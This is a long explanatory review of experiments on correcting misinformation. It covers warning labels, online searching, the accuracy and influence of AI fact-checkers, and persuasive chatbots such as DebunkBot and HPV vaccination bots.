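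A better design lets researchers calculate both how much a false claim raises belief and how much of that rise a correction removes. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes experiments from 2021 in which participants saw a false claim, a false claim with a correction, or neither.

### Which corrections worked better

Chan and Albarracín mainly wanted to find out when corrections work best. Corrections worked better when they explained in detail why the claim was false, when the audience was familiar with the topic, and when the topic was not politically polarised. Albarracín said polarised misinformation was more than twice as hard to debunk. Corrections also worked better when they fitted the recipient's politics or replaced bad news with good.

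These findings are less certain than they sound because they rely mainly on the combined effect and come from comparing studies that may also differ in other ways. For example, a topic could look harder to correct only because more of its studies measured persistence.

Experiments that vary the correction itself give more direct evidence. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, a correction that referred only vaguely to the false information and offered no alternative explanation did not reduce how often people relied on that information, compared with no correction. The vague correction worked when it included an alternative explanation, and a correction that addressed the false information directly worked even without one.

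The order of the parts seems to matter much less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments in which every correction substantially reduced belief in myths. In one of them, format accounted for about 2% of the variation in responses, compared with 28% when the analysis included people who saw no correction. Editors should therefore focus more on identifying the error clearly than on whether the myth or the fact comes first.

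### Why other results look more favourable

Reviews of health misinformation have reached more optimistic conclusions. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín quote a 2024 paper in which Heiss and colleagues conclude from earlier meta-analyses that corrections reduce false beliefs among people who see them. One of those meta-analyses, from 2021, covered 6,086 participants. Heiss and colleagues name science as a possible exception, but they base this on the combined effect, so the contrast with health is partly an artefact of that measure.

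Some of the gap between science and other topics remains when the measures match. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found correction effects of 1.14 to 1.33 for misinformation in general, about three times the 0.39 for science. The choice of topics may explain this, because research outside science has often used reports of accidents or political events. Many people already have a settled opinion about vaccines, but not about an accident they have just read about.

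The comparison group also determines what a pooled result can show. *The effectiveness of refutation text* pooled 76 studies of science misconceptions and found a consistent advantage for texts that refute a misconception over texts that do not. A teacher choosing between two textbook chapters needs that comparison, but the comparison doesn't show how much of a false belief remains after reading.

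The same correction can also affect two audiences differently. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested how fact-checking articles about political rumours affected French and American readers. The articles lowered belief in both countries, but much less in France, where left-leaning readers changed their minds more than right-leaning ones. Prior beliefs probably matter in a similar way for polarised science topics.

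Studies also report results in different units. In experiments conducted simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, 22 fact-checks of misinformation in general lowered belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Comparing this result with a d of 0.39 requires knowing how widely the ratings varied.

### How long the effect lasts, and whether behaviour follows

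In the four-country experiments, most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. In a study of political misinformation, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed people two social media posts containing fact-checks, advice on spotting fake news, or news about misinformation. But when they surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

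The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different materials and claims. But the effect of a single short correction may wear off quickly, so a platform that measures belief only in the minutes after a label appears could overestimate the label's benefit.

Changing a belief also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes an experiment in which climate sceptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated control article. In the final sample of 935 people, belief that climate change is urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that also covered support for climate policy, personal action and a donation to a charity rose by only 0.07 standard deviations.

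An earlier experiment, *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, told people how much climate scientists agree. Their beliefs shifted in the short run, but they became no more likely to support action or give real money. Many also doubted the information.

Neither experiment tested a correction of one specific false claim or concerned vaccination, but a similar gap seems likely when fact-checkers correct false claims about vaccines. A parent who learns that vaccines do not cause autism may still worry about side effects, or have no clinic nearby. Fact-checkers should therefore not assume that correcting a belief will always lead to a vaccination.

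### Labels for people who distrust fact-checkers

Warning labels are much shorter than the corrections in most of these experiments, and many people say they distrust the fact-checkers who write them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants judged true and false headlines, most of them political. One group saw no labels, and the other saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines.

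The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 30% of people would otherwise believe a false headline, a warning would lower that to about 22% on average, and to about 26% among the most distrustful.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) offers several possible explanations for why warning labels still work on people who are sceptical of fact-checkers. These people may trust fact-checkers' skills but object to their choice of claims. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly out of party loyalty. The labels may also prompt people to look at headlines more carefully.

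The labels in these experiments were correct, so the results don't show what happens when a checker labels a true headline false.

### Unlabelled falsehoods look more credible

Warnings can also change how people see content that has none. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw no labels, while the other saw six of the false headlines labelled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

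On a scale from 0 to 100, the warnings lowered the average accuracy rating of labelled false headlines from 22.0 to 18.7. But the average rating rose to 22.9 for false headlines without a warning, and from 53.0 to 54.2 for true headlines. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more prominent "FALSE" stamp. When no headlines were labeled, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines were stamped, this fell to 16.1% for those with the stamp but rose to 36.2% for those without it.

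It can be rational to treat a missing label as evidence that a headline is true. Suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of each kind without making mistakes. They label the 25 false headlines they find, leaving 75 unlabelled. Of these, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true has risen from 50% to 67%. But readers who reason this way will also find the 25 unchecked false headlines more credible.

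Labelling true headlines as well solves the problem in this example. If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 true headlines they examined, 50 unlabelled ones remain, half of them true, so readers can't infer anything about a headline's truth from a missing label. In the second experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps eliminated and even slightly reversed the effect.

The effect should also be small when fact-checkers cover few posts. If they examined only 2% of the headlines, 50 of the 99 without a warning would be true, about the same share as before. An automated checker could cover nearly everything, so readers would have more reason to trust posts without a warning, and each false post it missed could do more harm.

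### Searching can make a false story more convincing

People are often told to look up suspicious stories online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments in the United States, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Participants judged whether recent news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Some experiments compared separate groups, while others had the same people judge an article before and after searching. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true.

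The table shows how much searching changed the share of judgements that rated an article as true, in percentage points. The last column, a rough measure of discernment, is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different people, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
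| 3. Same people, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Different people, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. It often raised belief in true articles too, so it didn't always make people worse at telling them apart. The COVID-19 experiment, the closest to science, is more concerning because the rise for true articles was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed to "false".

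Poor search results are the likely cause. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that the two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove cause and effect.

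Searching for a topic in neutral words is safer than using a false article's own wording. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Searching for "bixonimania" before 2026 posed the same problem, because the invented name led to the team's own material.

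Searching doesn't always increase belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for more information. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Like Aslett's study, this one compared the same people before and after a search, so that part of the design doesn't explain their different results. Perhaps good information about these videos' claims was easier to find.

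### Doubt can spread to true information

Hoes and colleagues also measured whether efforts against misinformation make people doubt true statements. Their study involved 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. After seeing the two posts, participants rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements, mainly about politics, on a four-point scale.

In the United States, fact-checks that focused on the politician behind a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points, but also lowered ratings of true ones by 0.11. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself did not significantly lower ratings of true statements there. In Poland, claim-focused fact-checks lowered ratings of true statements by 0.16 points, while politician-focused ones had no significant effect on them. Changing the focus therefore does not reliably stop fact-checks from lowering ratings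 of true statements. None of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

Both kinds of fact-check still improved discernment in the United States, because belief in false statements fell further than belief in true ones. The advice on spotting fake news and the news coverage of misinformation did not improve discernment there. In Poland, none of the interventions improved discernment, and news coverage made it worse when it gave no context about how common misinformation is.

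Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, but people usually see far more true ones. In Science Feedback's survey, 10.6% of the sampled posts on X were misleading. If the American fact-checks about politicians changed belief in the posts in such a sample as much as they did in the experiments, the total loss of belief in true posts would be about two and a half times the total loss of belief in false ones.

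That sum gives every post equal weight, though believing in a fake cancer cure could do far more harm than slightly doubting an accurate report. The effects were also brief, and the statements weren't chosen to be representative of science.

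## The ChatGPT headline experiment: what wrong and unsure verdicts do to readers

Most research on corrections tests accurate ones, but automated checkers are sometimes wrong or unsure. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how accurate, wrong and unsure verdicts affect readers. They used US political headlines, not scientific claims, and the now-obsolete ChatGPT 3.5.

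### How the experiment worked

The 2,159 participants broadly matched the US population. Each saw the same 40 real headlines, half of them true and half false. One group answered whether they believed each headline. The other answered whether they would share it, because asking people about accuracy can change what they share. The team divided each group into four conditions:

- **No check.** Participants saw only the headlines.
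- **Forced AI check.** ChatGPT's answer appeared under every headline.
- **Optional AI check.** Participants could click a button to see ChatGPT's answer.
- **Human check.** A fact-check written by a person appeared under every headline.

The team got the AI checks by telling ChatGPT that they had seen each claim that day and asking whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT could not search the web. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. It was right about 21 of the 40 headlines, one more than a program that called everything false would have been.

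### Why catching 90% of false headlines did not help

The forced AI checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points in the belief group, and the optional ones lowered it by 0.3. Neither change was statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for the forced checks ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so a large benefit is unlikely. The AI checks barely changed discernment in sharing. Human checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing.

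Greater belief in true headlines accounted for 15.6 of those 18.1 points. Each human check opened by stating clearly whether the claim was true or false, so the human checks confirmed all 20 true headlines, while ChatGPT confirmed three. Readers seem to need such confirmation, because *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of how people judge news, found that they tend to be too sceptical of true stories.

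The comparison doesn't show that people prefer checks by humans. The team didn't tell participants who had written the human checks. It collected the responses to those checks a year after the others, at the request of the journal's reviewers. The human checks were also all correct and included comments on the publisher's reputation.

The next table compares the forced AI checks with no check, in percentage points. A dash means that the team reported no significant change.

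| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, confirmed | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | – | – |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | – |
| False, called false | 18 | – | – |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief, but the four incorrect ones made people doubt true headlines. Those four lowered average belief across all 20 true headlines by about 2.6 points. The two unsure verdicts on false headlines raised average belief across all 20 false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these six verdicts account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment.

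Six headlines are a small sample, and the result for unsure verdicts on false news comes from only two. Something else about those two stories may have made people more willing to believe them after reading ChatGPT's answer. In its unsure answers, ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and some readers may have taken this as mild support.

### When people choose whether to look

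In the optional condition, people in the belief group opened the AI check for 54% of the headlines on average. About half of the participants opened nearly all the checks, and the rest opened only a few.

People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened ChatGPT's answer, even when the answer correctly called it false. They were also more willing to share every kind of headline they had checked. The answers may not have caused these differences, because the people who opened them may have differed from those who didn't. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some participants had already made up their minds and opened the answer to confirm their view or to see whether the AI was wrong.

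The averages support that explanation. If reading the checks had caused all the differences between headlines people checked and headlines they didn't, it would have lowered discernment by about 28 points for the checked headlines. Since people checked 54% of headlines, discernment across the whole condition would have been about 15 points lower, but it was only 0.3 points lower. Most of the difference must therefore come from who opened the checks and for which headlines.

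If a platform puts a checker behind a button and compares users who click with users who don't, it could conclude that a harmless tool spreads misinformation, or that a useless one works. It can avoid this mistake by randomly choosing which users get the button.

### Which findings depend on the old model

ChatGPT's error rates depend on the model used. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so its training data may not have covered them. A model with web access could have confirmed many more of them.

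At first, better models alone did not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without help, the standard models scored 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Step-by-step reasoning added little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the team gave it summaries of those articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so this mostly tested whether a model could find and copy an existing answer.

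A more recent experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, question a chatbot about each one, and rate it again. One chatbot used left-leaning news sources and presented a left-leaning view, and the other did the same for the right. In the first study everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

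The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The table shows the average change in trust in each study, in points on the scale.

| Verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
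| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts therefore helped with both true and false headlines. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change might have happened anyway. But repeated rating alone is unlikely to explain why trust moved in opposite directions after right and wrong verdicts.

False alarms did harm with GPT-5.1 as well as with ChatGPT 3.5. In the first study, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. On these figures, definite verdicts raise average trust in true news only if more than about 51% of them are right. ChatGPT 3.5 gave seven definite verdicts on true headlines and got three right, or 43%. GPT-5.1 was well above 51%, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

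The effect of unsure verdicts seems less general. "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of the newer studies, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in them. The wording may matter, since "unverifiable" after a web search suggests that no good evidence exists, while "it is possible" leaves the question open. Abstaining still isn't neutral, because "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines in the first of the newer studies.

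Accuracy may be lower outside such experiments, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible. Many claims have no published fact-check, as the SciClops experiment showed for health claims.

### What people already believe

The chatbots' politics made little difference. Correct verdicts lowered trust in false headlines about equally whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their views. A chatbot seen as politically distant was less effective only when it confirmed a true headline that was unwelcome to the reader's side. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

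People's views on the topic itself mattered more in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026). Participants read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An automated checker then correctly reported that gun ownership hadn't changed. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim.

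In the second of two studies, the researchers told some of the 1,072 participants that the checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim by about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also weakened the influence of prior views. If two people's prior views were three points apart on a seven-point scale, their belief after the correction was expected to differ by about 1.3 points if both were told 67%, and by about 0.8 if both were told 97%.

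The study had no group without a correction, so it can't show the effect of the check itself. It also tested only one claim, which suited supporters of gun control, and one correct verdict. Telling readers that a checker is highly accurate could make them more likely to accept its mistakes. A platform would at least need an honest accuracy figure for the kind of claim being checked, since a figure from political news would be a poor guide to accuracy on medical claims.

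### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers can catch a checker's mistakes when it explains its verdict. They used 80 participants and 200 claims based on Wikipedia, which other people had written to be hard to judge. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons".

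Some participants read ten passages from Wikipedia, as they might after a search, while others read an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. The first group judged 73% of claims correctly and the second 74%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, while reading the passages took two and a half.

Although the averages are similar, there was a large difference in how people coped with ChatGPT's mistakes. This table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly.

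| What people saw | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

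Based on the figures in the table, explanations work better on average than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, only slightly above that threshold. A current model would probably be well above it, and most readers would then save time and make fewer errors with explanations.

A better model's remaining errors could be harder to notice, however, because it should contradict itself less often. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it.

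### Showing both sides, or showing the evidence

Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. Overall, people did no better than with the Wikipedia passages.

A model that must argue both sides will produce an argument for each, even when the science is settled. When told to argue that the Neptune claim was false, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited the planet. It also said that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the statement that the planet has more than 13. Lucy Lu Wang's proposal to display supporting and refuting papers has an advantage here, because a search may find no papers for one side.

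A debate, in which AI systems also respond to each other, might expose such weak arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on 121 difficult claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. It compared debate with advice from a single AI system, for people with different prior beliefs about the pandemic.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the passages to ChatGPT's explanation did not clearly help readers. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but a wrong explanation may have led some readers to misjudge good evidence.

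Making the evidence shorter and easier to open may work better. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people a model's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with two short documents that people could open on the same screen. In earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources, but here 64% opened both documents for every claim.

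Participants could either use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, even when the explanation described why the model was uncertain. Explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. Between 55% and 57% of people with an explanation did so, compared with 83% of people without one.

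These participants were paid and had five minutes per claim, so people scrolling through a feed would probably read less. The team also hid the names of the sources, and some participants judged documents by whether they contained statistics. This shortcut is risky for scientific claims, since the bixonimania preprints also looked like research.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to prevent over-reliance is to have people decide first. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

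Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%.

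The total is 82.6%, better than either the people or the AI alone. The second person has to judge 38% of the cases. With an AI that is right only 52% of the time, as ChatGPT was on the 40 headlines, the total would be just under 71%, barely above the 70% that one person achieves alone.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with ten existing datasets, on subjects including medical diagnosis and fake videos. On average, its answers were right 4.5 percentage points more often than those of people who received AI advice in the usual way. In DeVerna's experiment, one of the ten datasets, the gain was 3 points, with an uncertainty range of −4 to +10, and about half of the headlines needed a second person.

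The procedure does not protect people from wrong verdicts, since it did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received ordinary advice switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

That stubbornness seems to conflict with the over-reliance that Si and colleagues found. The results may differ because their participants saw the explanation before forming an opinion, and many knew little about the topic. People who have already decided are harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The procedure makes good use of a reliable checker in a newsroom with two editors, but it is much less practical for a reader alone with a phone.

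### Whether people trust AI or human checkers more

Three publications from 2026 compare reactions to checks that people believe come from an AI system or a human, and they reach different answers.

*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State-led experiment in which 291 Americans saw six headlines in simulated social media posts. On average, they trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. They thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, argues that people see AI as objective but lacking human judgement, and that these two views cancel out.

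Readers' politics may also affect how they respond to verdicts. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* reports on experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. The posts covered climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. Checks labelled as AI reduced belief in false news more than checks labelled as human, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the news source's reputation. The summary doesn't separate the scientific topics from the others, so the pattern might not hold for vaccines alone.

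The third study, *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), asked 480 people to assess fact-checks on health or social topics. They rated AI checks lower in quality than human ones, but gave higher ratings to checks labelled as a human-AI collaboration.

The three studies measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. A reader can think a fact-check is poor and still believe the false story less after reading the fact-check. The studies also differed in topic, design and participants, so none of them is enough to decide which label a platform should use.

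Higher trust is not always better. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI system more followed its advice more often and relied less on the evidence. This was a correlation, but it suggests a risk in the popular "human and AI" label. If the human has only skimmed the AI's answer, the label could make readers less careful without making the verdict more reliable.

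## DebunkBot: changing beliefs through conversation

Most of the checkers described so far give every reader the same answer to a claim, but a chatbot can also respond to a person's reasons for believing it. The best-known test of this approach is DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that a short conversation with it lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

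Conspiracy theories explain events as the work of powerful people acting in secret. Some of those in the study were about the COVID-19 pandemic, but others were political, such as claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election.

### How the conversations worked

The participants, all Americans, each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

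The team then randomly assigned about 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which received their reasons and rating along with instructions to argue against the theory. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

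Suppose a promising cancer trial stopped early, and someone believes this shows that drug companies are hiding a cure. A general article might explain that cancer is many different diseases without mentioning that trial. A chatbot can explain why trials stop early and respond if the person raises another point.

### How much belief fell

In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In relative terms, it fell by 21% in the discussion group and 1% in the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points, and the relative falls were 19% and 3%. These figures come from the original paper, before a correction to the data.

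Most people did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended with a belief rating below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. For theories about the pandemic, it was 11.8 points.

The team surveyed the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and the participants' average belief had hardly changed since the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect lasted unusually long. In Hoes and colleagues' study, the effects of reading two short posts had disappeared among American participants within a week.

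The first experiment's result corresponds to an effect size (d) of 1.15, about three times the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín found for written corrections of science misinformation. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because leaving out everyone with a rating below 50 made the ratings vary less, which raised d. With the standard deviation of 25 points used in the earlier example, the same fall of 16.8 points would give a d of about 0.67.

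To check the chatbot's accuracy, the team hired a professional fact-checker, who examined all 128 claims in a set of sample conversations covering the main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading.

That check doesn't show whether the chatbot can tell which theories are false, because the researchers told it to argue against all of them. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were too few of them to rule out a large fall or a large rise. A public version of DebunkBot would need a reliable way to decide which claims to argue against. If it relied on an automated checker, a persuasive chatbot would argue against any true claim that the checker wrongly flagged.

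### The expression of concern

In June 2026, *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems. The published analysis applied the criteria for including participants differently from how the paper described, and an error in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the paper's exact figures hard to reproduce.

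The authors reported the problems to Science themselves and supplied a new analysis. They say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

On 29 September 2026 the authors added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The two experiments now have 748 and 1,346 participants, for a total of 2,094, down from 2,190 in the original paper. Of the 2,094, 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. Belief still falls by about 20% on average, and the effect still lasts two months. In the archive, the authors describe the corrected tables as final, but Science does not appear to have published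 its own conclusion yet.

A reanalysis by the original authors can show that the errors did not produce the result, but replication by other researchers is stronger evidence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how close those experiments came to 20%.

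### Why the conversations work

The evidence in the conversations seems to matter more than the fact that an AI presents it. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on about 1,300 people, and the effect held up in most of them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

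*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people, which found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the experiment covered other questionable ideas as well as conspiracy theories. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots work on health topics even though people know they are AI.

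If people change their beliefs mainly because of the evidence, a well-written page of facts might work nearly as well as a chatbot. The 2024 study can't show whether it would, because its control group talked about unrelated subjects.

### A chatbot against a leaflet

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a vaccination trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, but who had not had it as far as the parent knew. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at only 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

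The team randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group received no message. The other three spent at least three minutes either reading their government's HPV information (one group) or talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o (two groups). The team gave the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed it to encourage vaccination. It answered one group in its usual style and the other in no more than three sentences at a time.

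The government information raised parents' intention to vaccinate by a d of 0.53 compared with no message, the usual chatbot by 0.48, and the brief chatbot by 0.33. The difference between the government text and the usual chatbot is well within the margin of error, so the text did at least as well without any tailoring. The brief chatbot may have done worse because it gave less information. It wrote about 370 words per parent, compared with 820 for the usual chatbot and roughly 600 to 700 in the government texts.

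After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intention, while the government information still had a modest one. None of the three raised the share of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups also dropped out before giving a rating immediately afterwards, compared with 13% of those assigned the government information and 10% of those who received no message. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically, but a health service would have to allow for some people not finishing a conversation.

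The effect faded quickly, which seems to conflict with DebunkBot's results. The HPV conversations could be much shorter, and they encouraged a decision about a child's health, which may depend on more than one mistaken belief. DebunkBot's participants had each named a specific theory and the evidence for it, so the chatbot had more specific claims to address.

### A trial that changed behaviour

A larger trial in China did find a change in behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 middle-school classes to two weeks of access to an HPV vaccine chatbot or to the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls who had not yet had the vaccine. Most families in China pay for it themselves.

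| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |

In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 1.8% in the other group, a difference of about one parent in 19. Most of that difference came from appointments, some of which may not have led to a vaccination.

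Parents' willingness did not change significantly compared with the other group. About three quarters were already willing before the trial, so the chatbot may have mainly helped willing parents to act. Besides safety, many asked whether the girl was eligible, what it would cost and how to book. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial were much more reluctant, which could explain why that chatbot did not increase vaccination.

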